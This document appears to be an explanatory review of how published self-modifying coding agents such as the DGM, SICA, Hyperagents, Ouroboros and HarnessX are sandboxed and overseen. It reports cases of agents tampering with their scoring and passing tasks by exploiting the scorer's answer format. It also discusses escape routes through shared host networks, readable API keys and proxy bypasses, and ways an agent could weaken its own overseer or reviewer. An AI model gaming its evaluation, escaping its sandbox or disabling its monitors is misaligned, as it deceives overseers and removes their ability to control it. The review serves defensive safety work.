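# Containment and oversight in published self-modifying agent systems

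## What is a self-modifying agent system, and what can go wrong inside one?

In a self-modifying agent system, an agent built on a language model edits the code or prompts that control its later behaviour. The system scores each new version on a benchmark, a set of test tasks with automatic checks, and builds further versions from the ones it keeps. Research groups published several such systems in 2025 and 2026. Most work on programming tasks, because an agent that gets better at editing code in general should also get better at editing its own.

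The idea of a self-modifying agent predates language models by decades. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace it from self-referential learning programs of the 1980s to the Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. Nobody can supply such proofs for real software, so recent systems make the change, run tests and check the score instead. This approach depends on the score measuring what it should and on the agent staying inside the environment its developers built for it. Developers report using sandboxes, human review, change records and protected scoring code as safeguards, but it is much less clear how much those measures would catch.

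A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions. The harness also writes the prompts, stores memory, offers tools such as a command line, and controls when to call the model again and when to stop. Ren and colleagues call the harness a "scaffold" and write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's numerical weights and Σ is the harness. Training changes θ, but the systems described here change only Σ. These changes carry over to later tasks, unlike working notes, which are lost when a task ends.

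### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), built by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, starts from one deliberately simple coding agent (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). The agent has two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views files and overwrites them whole. An outer loop, the program around the agent, picks parents, runs evaluations and decides which versions to keep in an archive.

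An iteration begins with parent selection. The outer loop draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour high scores and few children. If an agent solves a share α of its benchmark tasks and already has n working children, its weight in the draw is

w = s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n).

An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. The weighting is designed so that weak agents with no children are still selected occasionally.

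The outer loop then diagnoses a failure by sending the parent's log from a failed task to a separate model, OpenAI's o1. That model proposes one improvement to the agent and writes it as a GitHub issue, the kind of request programmers file against a project. The prompt asks for a general improvement and rules out fixes for one particular repository. It also includes the benchmark's private tests, so the model that directs the agent's next edit can see tests that are hidden from the agent while it solves tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coding the answers would be an easy way to score well, and report that they manually inspected logs and edits and found no sign of it.

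The parent then treats the issue as an ordinary programming task in its own repository. It opens the files and writes the change, which produces a child. This step uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay frozen throughout.

The DGM tests each child in stages because 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, cost about $350 to run. The experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for solvability. A child first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. Polyglot, the second benchmark, has exercises in several programming languages and only two stages, with 10 tasks and then 50.

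Finally, the outer loop decides whether to add the child to the archive. The child must compile and still be able to edit a codebase, but it need not beat its parent. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run kept basic editing ability. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, meaning the chain of parent versions and code changes that leads to it, includes two versions that scored below their own parents, which a rule requiring improvement would have excluded.

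Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the best agent scored 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50-task subset and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is more trustworthy because the search selected the best agent using the subset, so some of its gain there is probably luck. These scores are low by late-2026 standards, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the whole gain came from changes to the harness. The edits resemble changes a human engineer might make, such as adding a tool that replaces a string instead of overwriting the file, making several attempts at each task, and using another model call to choose among them.

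Both parts of the method seem to matter. The SWE-bench score reached only 39.0% when the original agent did all the editing, and 23.0% when there was no archive and each version built on the last working one.

A held-out test, a set of tasks that the agent never sees during the search and that is used only for final scoring, can help check whether the gains are an artefact of the scoring. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%, and memorised SWE-bench answers cannot explain that. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%. The evidence from the Polyglot run is weaker. Its best agent moved from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of two or three tasks each time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also present these results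 as generalisation across models, which is a generous reading of such small differences.

### What each system can change

The editable region is the set of files and settings that the agent is permitted or able to change. It varies considerably from system to system.

Self-modification is narrowest in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which the user supplies a starting program, marks which blocks of code can change, and writes a function that scores the result. A fixed controller then samples earlier programs from a database, builds a prompt from them, sends it to a Gemini model, applies the change the model proposes, runs the scoring function, and stores the new program with its score. For a problem about graphs, the scoring function might run the evolved code to produce a graph, check that the graph has the required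 property, and return its size. The best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source frameworks that followed. According to Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius, the company now offers AlphaEvolve as a generally available cloud service.

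Such a pipeline evolves a program that solves the user's problem, but generally not the agent that writes the program. One partial exception is an optional setting in AlphaEvolve in which the model also suggests instructions for its own prompts. These instructions evolve in a separate database, so part of what steers the model changes. Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the model it runs on. This is a kind of self-improvement, but the loop is far slower and includes training a model.

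In the DGM, the diagnosis step is hand-written and the agent cannot change it. This works for programming, where getting better at the tasks also makes the agent better at editing itself, but getting better at writing poetry would not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two roles in one editable program: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent's entire instruction is a single line telling it to modify any part of the codebase.

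The hyperagents showed no advantage over the DGM on Polyglot, where their median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50-task subset and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. They outperformed the unmodified DGM at predicting whether conferences accepted or rejected papers, with a median of 71% against 0%, although part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. A version of the DGM that the researchers had customised by hand for the task reached 59%, which was not significantly different from the hyperagents' result. Along the way, the hyperagents wrote themselves a performance tracker and a persistent memory of what earlier generations had tried.

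*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a system that always selects the best agent version in its archive to edit the agent's full Python codebase. Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The editable code contains the agent's oversight mechanisms, including an overseer, which is a second model that watches the running agent and can cancel it. The codebase also contains two of the benchmarks.

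| System | Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of the user's program; optionally, instructions in the model's prompt | Controller, scoring function, code outside the marked blocks |
| DGM | The coding agent's own Python code, including prompts, tools and workflow | Model weights, diagnosis step, parent selection, archive rules |
| SICA | The agent's full codebase, including tools, sub-agents and overseer; two benchmarks sit in the same codebase | Model weights, the rule that picks the best version |
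| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent: prompts, output parsing, tools, memory and logging, error handling, control flow, number and arrangement of model calls | Evaluator, task data, model weights, number of iterations, parent selection (except in one preliminary experiment) |

The Hyperagents row is based on an explicit list in an appendix, where Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that they set the boundary for safety, to prevent the agent from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. The other rows are based on the developers' descriptions of each loop.

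The DGM row leaves out the evaluator, the code and data that turn an agent's output into a score, because the paper is unclear about whether self-modification extends to it. The method section excludes only archive maintenance and parent selection from self-modification, while the ethics statement includes the agent's own codebase "and evaluation harnesses" in its scope, which may just be loose wording. Calling a part "fixed" in a design description means only that the procedure never has the agent change it. An agent with a shell may still be able to access it.

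### Evaluator tampering and sandbox escape

Evaluator tampering happens when an agent changes the evaluator, or the signals the evaluator reads, in a way that stops the score from measuring the work. For example, an agent might rewrite a test so that it always passes, or print the text that the scoring script takes as proof of success. Evaluator isolation means keeping the evaluator where the agent cannot read it, cannot write to it, or can do neither.

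Two related terms are broader. Harness tampering is any change to the harness that breaks the integrity of how versions are run, scored, selected, recorded or passed on, so it also covers an agent that falsifies its own history. Objective hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and it can happen even when the evaluator is intact. SICA's formula for choosing the best version makes this possible. Half of the utility comes from the benchmark score, a quarter from low cost (measured against a cap of $10 per problem) and a quarter from speed (measured against a limit of 300 seconds). An agent that instantly returned a blank answer to every problem, at almost no cost, would earn about 0.5, the same as an agent that solved every problem but used nearly all the money and time allowed. The published scores show no version of SICA drifting towards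 blank answers, but an agent could exploit the formula this way without changing any scoring code.

The second failure is a sandbox escape. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, network and computing resources that running code can reach. An agent escapes when it reaches files, machines or networks beyond the sandbox's intended limits. For example, it might write to a folder on the host machine or use a password left in a configuration file. An escape need not raise the agent's benchmark score, so the score may not reveal it. The two failures can also combine if the evaluator is outside the sandbox and the agent escapes and alters the evaluator.

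Neither definition requires intent. A search that makes many edits and favours whatever scores well can produce a tampered evaluator the same way it produces a better editing tool.

### Inheritance, and what a safeguard can do about it

A bad edit can spread further in these systems than in an ordinary program, because each child starts as a copy of its parent's code. If the edit survives selection, every descendant inherits it unless a later edit happens to undo it.

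Tampering also makes an agent more likely to have descendants. If a DGM agent that really solves 20% of its tasks alters its scoring to show 90%, its weight in the parent draw rises from about 0.05 to 0.98 by the formula above, and its children inherit both the altered code and the inflated scores. The DGM bars agents with a perfect score from becoming parents, so a version that faked 100% would leave no descendants, but that looks like a side effect of the rule rather than a defence. SICA is more exposed because it always builds on the version with the highest utility, so one inflated score would make a tampered version the ancestor of every later version until another overtook it.

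Direct evidence shows that inherited parts shape later behaviour, though it concerns useful or harmless parts. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that the first feature ideas in a run heavily influenced the later ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured a stronger effect when they moved hyperagents evolved on paper review and robot training to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics. Transferring only the meta agent produced a gain of 62 percentage points within 50 iterations, while transferring only the task agent produced a gain of 10. The benefit came mostly from the procedure for making edits. A flaw in that procedure could presumably also carry over into tasks where nobody had seen it arise.

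A safeguard can prevent an act, detect it, or record it for later. Suppose an agent tries to delete a test that it keeps failing. Read-only file permissions would prevent the deletion. A routine that compares the test files with a clean copy after each run would detect it. A log of every command would record it, whether or not anyone read the log. The DGM's archive records changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe it as an auditable lineage of code changes that allows rollback and later analysis, but using it to detect tampering requires an auditor, a person or model that inspects the changes.

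File permissions can protect a benchmark by blocking an agent's attempt to delete files, but if no log records the attempt, researchers studying misbehaviour won't learn of it. In Hyperagents, the agent can edit its own memory and logging code, so its notes about itself are weaker evidence than logs written by the outer loop.

Because later versions inherit edits from earlier ones, records are more valuable than they would be for a single program. If an auditor finds a tampered version forty iterations late, the developers can use the lineage to identify the descendants that carry the edit and discard that branch. But rolling back the archive can't recall data that an agent has already sent out of its sandbox or repair another machine that it has changed, so developers have to rely more on prevention for escapes.

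## What sandboxes do developers report, and what do those sandboxes restrict?

The released code of the DGM, Hyperagents and SICA uses Docker, which runs programs in containers. A container can be almost fully isolated or barely isolated, depending on a few lines of configuration.

### How a container separates code from the machine

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system gives a restricted view of the computer. Docker starts a container from an image, a packaged set of system files, libraries and programs. A process inside the container that lists the top-level directory sees the image's files instead of the host's. It sees only the processes in its container and, by default, only the container's network interfaces. An agent that deletes every file it can find therefore deletes the container's copies, and the developers can start another container from the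 same image.

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every request to read a file, start a process or open a connection. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run coding agents, requests from a container go directly to that kernel, so a flaw in it could let code escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel needs another flaw, in the software that imitates the hardware, to reach the host.

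Developers can also put gVisor between a container and the host kernel. It handles most of the container's requests itself, so few reach the kernel. Pure computation runs at about the same speed, but work that constantly opens and closes files, which coding agents do a lot, can run 10 to 200 times slower. Startup time is less of an obstacle to stronger isolation, since a stripped-down Firecracker virtual machine boots in under 125 milliseconds and an iteration of the DGM takes hours.

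An agent is probably more likely to escape these systems by a simpler route than a kernel exploit, such as writing to a shared host folder. An exploit takes skill and a suitable flaw, while writing to the folder takes only an ordinary command. Anthropic rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and that of containers as "setup dependent".

### What a sandbox can limit

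Most of that setup concerns files, the network, time and memory, and credentials.

A new container has no access to the host's files. Developers usually mount a host folder inside it so that the agent has something to work on and its results outlast the container. If the mount is read-write, an edit inside the container changes the original on the host. A self-modifying agent has to edit its own code, but it can edit a copy. Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes describes a mode that mounts the repository read-only and gives the agent a private clone inside a virtual machine.

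By default, a Docker container can open connections to the internet. Developers can block this access completely or route the traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards only approved connections. They can also give the container the host's network, which removes the network separation between the two. According to *The host's network namespace should be hidden from containers*, a rule in Datadog's security-monitoring product, the container then has access to every network interface on the host and can reach services that accept connections only from the same machine. Some databases and administration tools don't require a password for such connections.

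Limits on running time, memory and processors stop a faulty agent from hanging or exhausting the machine. The sample configuration in Anthropic's guide allows 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. These limits do little to prevent tampering or escape, because copying a key or editing a test file takes well under a second.

Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program act on someone's account. An agent that can read a key can use it for anything the key allows, even if the agent has read-only access to the file that holds it. Anthropic therefore describes ways to keep credentials outside the sandbox. It also warns developers to exclude or clean up files such as .env, where programmers commonly store keys, before mounting a folder.

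### What the developers report

The papers and the documentation of the released code give different amounts of detail, and for Hyperagents they appear to conflict.

| System | Reported in the paper | Described for the released code |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Isolated sandboxes, time and resource limits, limited network access, no ability to modify the host | Docker; API keys in the host account's shell settings |
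| Hyperagents | Docker containers, restricted workspace, no general external network access, limits on time, memory and compute | Third-party documentation: Docker on the host's network, repository mounted read-write, API keys in a file in that repository, timeouts of up to six hours |
| SICA | Time and cost limits per benchmark problem; no mention of a sandbox | Docker; API keys passed into the container; optional tokens for visiting webpages |

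Zhang, Hu and colleagues state in the DGM paper's safety discussion that all execution and self-modification took place in isolated sandboxes, with a strict time limit on each run. Their ethics statement also lists resource limits, "limited network access" and no ability to modify the host. "Limited network access" could mean anything from a single permitted address to a firewall that blocks a few ports.

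The README, the introductory page of the released code, is no more specific and lists no mounts or network rules. In it, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ask users to check that Docker works and to store their OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the host account's shell settings. They also warn that the repository runs "untrusted, model-generated code" that may behave destructively. Any mount or network settings in the public source code would be the defaults for new users, and not necessarily those used in the original two-week run.

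Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that the agents in Hyperagents ran in Docker containers with a restricted workspace, no general external network access, and limits on time, memory and compute. According to the instructions given to the model, which their appendix reproduces, the command-line tool has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror, a copy of the public package collections. The sandbox therefore had at least one network route besides the connection to the model.

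A sentence in a tool description cannot block a connection, so a reliable block has to come from the network configuration. Anthropic explains in an engineering post that defences in the model shape what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it is able to do. It reports that one such defence, the automatic mode of its coding agent Claude Code, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. That is useful, but roughly one in six still get through, and a self-modifying system may run for hundreds of iterations.

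Hyperagents restricts network access much less, according to documentation of its released code. A third party published the documentation on Mintlify, a platform for software manuals, and it looks machine-generated, so it is weaker evidence than the code itself. It describes a fresh container for each generation that shares the host's network so that the agent can reach the model providers. It also reports that the container mounts the whole repository read-write, and that the time limits are six hours for self-modification and five for evaluation. The reference page for the function that creates the container lists no parameters for memory, processors or network, and the safety page leaves memory and processor limits to the user. The safety page also describes the container as an incomplete security boundary and recommends a dedicated machine or virtual machine that holds no sensitive data.

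Both accounts could be true. A container on the host's network can reach whatever the host can reach. If the researchers' machines sat behind a company firewall with a package mirror, the agents would have had no general internet access even though Docker did nothing to restrict them. The tool description mentions a mirror, which is consistent with this explanation. The restriction would then come from the company's network, so someone who ran the same code on an ordinary cloud machine would not have it.

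The container mounts the root folder of the repository with write access. The setup instructions on Mintlify put the API keys in a .env file in that folder, so an agent with a shell could read them. After each generation, the outer loop restores the folder with two Git commands, which undo edits to tracked files and delete new ones. These commands don't affect files that the user has told Git to ignore, and the documentation advises users to ignore .env. If the code works as described, an agent could change .env and later generations would load the changed version, even though each starts in a fresh container.

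Robeyns and colleagues do not mention a sandbox or a container in the SICA paper, which is less informative on this point than the code. For safety, they rely on human observers and the overseer model, and they suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks. Their limit of 300 seconds per benchmark problem does not seem to apply while the agent edits itself. They write that this step can take about an hour, and one example log covers a self-edit of more than ten minutes.

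According to SICA's README, reproduced on the software catalogue page Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, users should always run the agent in the provided Docker container because it can execute shell commands. Someone who read only the paper might conclude that SICA ran directly on somebody's computer. The README promises only "some isolation" from the host, which helps to avoid accidental damage to files. Users pass the model providers' keys into the container as environment variables, which programs started by the agent can normally read. They can also supply tokens that let the agent visit webpages and read papers. The README lists no network restrictions. The published runs probably used the same container, and if so, it protected the host's files much better than it limited where the agent could send data.

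### The connection to the model

The language models these agents use, Claude and OpenAI's models, run on their providers' computers, and the harness sends them requests over the internet through an API. At each step, it sends the conversation so far, including the contents of files the agent has opened and the output of its commands, and receives the model's next action. The harness is also the code that the agent edits, so it runs inside the sandbox, which must let these requests out for the agent to reach its model.

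An agent can use this connection in ways the developers don't intend. An agent that edits its harness can change what goes into each request. It can also write a separate script that calls the API with the same key, and those calls would not appear in the harness's logs. Some providers' APIs also store files and run web searches, so an agent with access to one address can indirectly reach many others. Anthropic advises developers to make sure that an agent cannot use an allowed domain to trigger further network requests or send data out.

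A proxy can narrow the channel. In one setup Anthropic describes, developers start the container with no network and mount a single socket, a file through which programs on the same machine exchange data. The proxy listens at the other end, outside the sandbox. The harness sends its request to the socket without a key. The proxy checks that the destination is on the approved list, adds the key, forwards the request and logs it. The agent never has a key to copy, and it has no other network route. Developers could tighten this further by allowing only text-generation requests to one model, up to a fixed budget.

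Developers can use Docker's agent sandboxes instead of building their own. A proxy on the host adds the API keys, so they never enter the virtual machine, and the network policy denies outbound connections unless a rule allows them.

A simple proxy reads only the name of the site that the client requests and passes the encrypted contents through. Code in the sandbox may be able to give an approved name and still reach a different site, for example by domain fronting, which exploits services that host many sites behind one address. A proxy that decrypts the traffic, or receives the requests unencrypted, can check the real destination and keep a readable log.

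A strict proxy still forwards text to the model provider, and the agent can include anything it has read in that text. Running the model on the developers' own hardware would keep the text from the provider, but the sandbox would still need a connection to the model.

Pipelines built like AlphaEvolve can often run evolved programs without network access, because a fixed controller calls the model and the programs usually don't need to. For example, a program that searches for graphs can run with no network. Hyperagents can't isolate its programs this way, because the number and arrangement of model calls are part of what it evolves.

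### What an outsider can check

A paper's statement that its agents were sandboxed is evidence that the developers thought about containment, but it tells a reader very little about what an agent could reach. The same word fits a virtual machine whose only connection is a logging proxy and a container that shares the host's network and holds live keys. A reader would need these details to tell them apart:

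- **Runtime:** whether the agent ran in plain Docker, in Docker with gVisor or in a virtual machine, and whether its processes had administrator rights inside.
- **Mounts:** which host folders the container could see, which of them it could write to, and how the developers restored those folders between versions.
- **Network rules:** which addresses the agent could reach, including package mirrors, and whether the container, a proxy or a firewall around the whole machine imposed the limit.
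- **Credentials:** which keys the agent could read, what those keys allowed, and whether they had a spending limit.
- **Tests of the boundary:** what happened when the developers tried, from inside the sandbox, to open an outside webpage, write to the host or read a key.

Developers could report much of this in a short appendix, because they set many of these options in the command that starts the container. For example, the sample command in Anthropic's guide starts a container that has no network, runs as an ordinary user and cannot change the code mounted in it. Datadog gives a one-line command that prints the network mode of every container on a machine. If Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had saved its output with their results, readers would know whether the published Hyperagents runs used the host's network. They would still need the firewall rules to know what that network could reach.

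Developers also need to test the boundary, because a configuration that looks right can still leave a gap. For example, they might leave the container's network on and use the standard environment variables to direct programs to a proxy. Most common tools use those variables, but according to Anthropic, the built-in function for fetching webpages in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. A script that used this function would connect directly, and the proxy's log would not record the request. Developers could find the gap by running a one-line script inside the container.

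## Who reviews the changes an agent makes to itself, and what records are kept?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it has to let the agent edit its own code, and some of those edits may be harmful. A person or another model has to review the edits to catch the harmful ones. The reviewer can block an edit before the new version first runs, interrupt the agent during a run, or read the records later and discard the versions that contain the edit. Developers tend to call all of this "oversight", which makes it hard to tell when the review happens.

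Two systems from 2026 have an explicit gate, a set of checks that a change must pass before the system adopts it. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program while doing its ordinary work. One copy, called Hope, has been talking to the public and modifying itself since February 2026. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly edits the harness that another model uses to do tasks.

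| System | Before a change takes effect | During a run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | No human step | People monitor scores and code changes; no procedure given | Manual inspection of logs and edits; archive |
| Hyperagents | No human step reported | Human oversight; no procedure given | Public logs |
| SICA | The agent's own tests | Overseer model; web interface for people | Archive of versions and scores |
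| Ouroboros | Panel of models reviews each code change | Operator's stop command; external spending limit | Git history and review records |
| HarnessX | Model critic, then fixed checks; optional human approval, never used | Full recording of each task | Manifest and rollback target for each edit; rejected edits with reasons |

### Human oversight in the DGM and Hyperagents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues list human oversight among the DGM's safety precautions, and say in their safety discussion that they "actively monitor agent performance and code changes". In an appendix on future work, they write that the system evaluates proposed self-modifications "without any human intervention". Both statements can be true if people watched the scores and looked at edits while the system kept running without waiting for them. In that case, nobody approved an edit before the new version ran.

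The researchers manually inspected logs and edits, presumably to look for hard-coded test answers. They don't report how many edits they read, how closely they read them, or what finding would have made them stop the run. A person could probably have approved every edit, since the SWE-bench run produced 80 versions in about two weeks, or about one every four hours, though waiting for approval overnight would have made the run longer.

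The DGM's archive is a good record of the versions that worked, but it omits the broken ones, which were 39 of the 80 on the SWE-bench run. If an agent broke itself while trying to alter its scoring, it would be among those 39, and an auditor would learn more from it than from another improved editing tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues promise to release full agent logs, which may cover the discarded versions, as well as the lineage with its code changes, prompts and settings. The lineage has already revealed at least one case of an agent tampering with its scoring, in a side experiment.

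Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that they maintained human oversight throughout the Hyperagents experiments, again without describing what the humans did. They logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and evaluation results, and released the logs in the project's public repository so that anyone can audit the runs. Because the logs include failures, they fill the main gap in an archive that keeps only the surviving agents.

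They also warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". They expect sandboxing and controlled evaluation to become harder to sustain as these systems grow more capable, and frame the problem as how much people should trust a system without continuously verifying its decisions.

### SICA's overseer

SICA's overseer model provides the most developed live supervision of the three earlier systems. Robeyns and colleagues made it asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while the overseer reads. By default, the harness calls the overseer every 30 seconds and also on key events. The overseer receives a tree showing which agents have called which sub-agents, and a timeline of messages, tool calls and results, with long content cut short.

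The overseer returns a structured judgement on whether the agent is making progress and whether it is stuck in a loop. It can insert a message into the agent's context or, in serious cases, cancel the agent. Under its prompt, it must give at least one warning before cancelling an agent and should cancel sparingly, because a replacement often has to start from scratch. In a published example, it cancels a sub-agent that kept looping while trying to install a program and had ignored an earlier notification.

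Like that example, the instructions mostly concern wasted effort and drift from the task. They don't mention tampering with tests or leaving the sandbox. Robeyns and colleagues note that developers could add other grounds for cancelling an agent, and could run the overseer on a different model from the agent's.

The schedule allows about ten checks during a five-minute benchmark problem and 120 during an hour of self-editing. If an agent overwrote a test file, the overseer might see the command in the timeline up to 30 seconds later, unless shortening the timeline had removed it. The overseer could then cancel the agent, but the file would already have changed. This monitoring suits slow problems, such as an agent repeating the same steps, much better than quick ones.

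Because the overseer is part of the code that the agent edits, an agent could lengthen the interval between checks, weaken the prompt, shorten the timeline or delete the overseer. The current version's overseer would be running during that edit and could object. If it didn't, the next version would start with a weaker overseer or none.

Selection might even favour an edit that removes the overseer. SICA's utility rises by 0.025 for each dollar saved per problem, so if the overseer's model calls count towards the cost, an agent without an overseer scores slightly higher, unless it then wastes more than it saved on loops. There is no sign that this happened. Robeyns and colleagues list 14 changes, most of which concern editing files or finding code, and none mentions the overseer.

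SICA also has a web interface where people can follow every event as it happens. Robeyns and colleagues write that humans "can and do oversee all aspects" of such systems. The interface makes such oversight possible, but they don't report how much of the run anyone watched or whether anyone intervened.

### Ouroboros: a panel of models and a separate supervisor

Ouroboros keeps its code in Git, the standard tool for recording successive versions of a program. The agent changes itself by making a commit, which records a new version, and each commit has to go through a review:

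1. Fixed checks run first, covering version numbers, data boundaries and size.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes.
3. A panel of models reviews the diff against a written "constitution", a set of principles for the agent. If too few reviewers return a verdict, the result cannot count as a clean pass.
4. The system computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if it has changed. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one change and committing another.

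The panel does reject changes, and its recent block rate was 63.5%. In the 161 days to 6 August 2026, Hope made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and 1,085 self-modification commits. If all those commits came from those attempts, about 71% of attempts got through, so the panel must have blocked a much smaller share earlier in the period. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't break the blocks down by reason, and many could be for ordinary bugs. The block rate also doesn't show how many bad changes the panel missed.

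The reviewers are all models, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that these models can share the agent's blind spots. The owner can also choose a cheaper setting that skips an additional reviewer that reads the whole repository. Without that reviewer, the panel is more likely to miss a change that looks harmless in the diff but causes damage when combined with code elsewhere.

A separate launcher and supervisor start the agent and watch its processes from outside the repository that the agent edits. When the operator sends the stop command, the supervisor acts on it before the agent handles the message, and ends all the agent's processes. The spending limit is also external. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no episode in which the agent resisted shutdown. This separation is an advantage over SICA, where the component that can cancel an agent is part of the agent's own code.

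The review logic, however, is inside the repository that the agent can edit. Guards block ordinary writes to governance files, but in the most permissive of three modes the agent can change even protected files if the change passes review, so the review process can approve changes to itself. Hope has already come close to this. Its in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the reviewing model, so Hope rewrote the code that selects which files to include. The new version favours the files that the rest of the program depends on most. That seems sensible, but it means the agent wrote the rule for what its reviewer reads. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't specify whether the commit panel uses the same rule.

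### HarnessX: several edits that passed, then a regression

HarnessX splits the editing work into four roles, all played by Claude Opus 4.6. The Digester summarises the logs, the Planner identifies possible directions, the Evolver writes candidate edits, and the Critic decides which are worth adopting. Ordinary code then makes the final decision by checking that the documentation is complete, the settings are valid, any new code runs, and the new harness doesn't fail a task that an earlier one solved.

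Each candidate comes with a manifest that lists the changed files, the evidence that the change works, and the tasks it should fix or might break. Reviewers can compare those predictions with the next round's results. For every adopted edit, the system stores an earlier version that developers can restore. It also keeps rejected edits and the reasons for rejecting them. Chen, Lu and colleagues also provide an optional step in which a person approves edits above a chosen level of risk. They did not use this step in their experiments, so the results can't show what a person would have caught.

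In one experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled customer-service conversations for a telecoms company and had to follow its rules. In each of rounds 2 to 6, HarnessX adopted an edit adding another reminder to the harness. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100% in round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as the reminders began to conflict. In round 7, the Critic noted that all five previous edits were of the same type, but it approved a sixth because most earlier predictions had come true and the record showed no regressions. The success rate then fell to 80.7%. It recovered by round 9, after the system replaced the reminders with a structural change.

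Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the gate counts success. It gives the agent two attempts at each task and records the task as solved if either attempt works. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a recorded success is

1 − (1 − p)².

If an agent's chance of solving a task in one attempt falls from 95% to 70%, its chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts falls only from 99.75% to 91%. Several edits can therefore each make the agent less reliable on a task while the gate still records it as solved, and one more edit can then make many tasks fail at once. The experimental settings also list changes of up to 5% in a single round as noise to ignore, which may be why the drop from 100% to 94.7% over two rounds was not flagged.

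Chen, Lu and colleagues state as a design principle that the fixed checks guarantee "no regression" even when the models make mistakes. The telecoms run is a clear counterexample. The gate compares each candidate with the recent record, one edit at a time, so it is poor at catching damage that builds up gradually. Tampering could build up in the same way. For example, one edit could add an unused function and another could connect it to the scoring output, with neither looking suspicious alone. To catch this, a reviewer would need to compare the current version with a much older one as well as with its parent.

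Later inspection of the logs found another problem that the gate had missed. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, HarnessX adopted an edit that raised the success rate from 74.8% to 79.6%, but some of the newly passed tasks had passed by exploiting regularities in the answer format that the scorer accepted. A pass-or-fail score could not have separated those tasks from the ones the agent had really solved. Two rounds after the edit, the system added a guard against this exploit.

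### What a usable change record needs

An auditor who finds a suspicious version of an agent has to work out where the edit came from, which other versions contain it, and whether the scores of the affected versions are reliable.

Every version needs a link to its parent, which the DGM's archive and Git both provide. Discarded versions need links too, or an auditor will see only the attempts that worked.

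The record also needs the full diff, including changes to prompts, settings and installed packages. HarnessX's manifest has a one-line summary of each file change, which makes changes easier to find. But the model that writes the edit also writes the summary, and the summary of a bad edit can look ordinary.

The outer loop or a proxy should write the logs to a place where the agent has no write access. SICA's agent updates its own change log as part of a self-edit, and the hyperagents kept notes on earlier generations. Such notes can be wrong even without tampering. In the examples that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reproduce, two records contradict each other about generation 64 of the paper-reviewing agent. A note lists its acceptance rate as 53%, while a summary lists its rejection rate as 53%.

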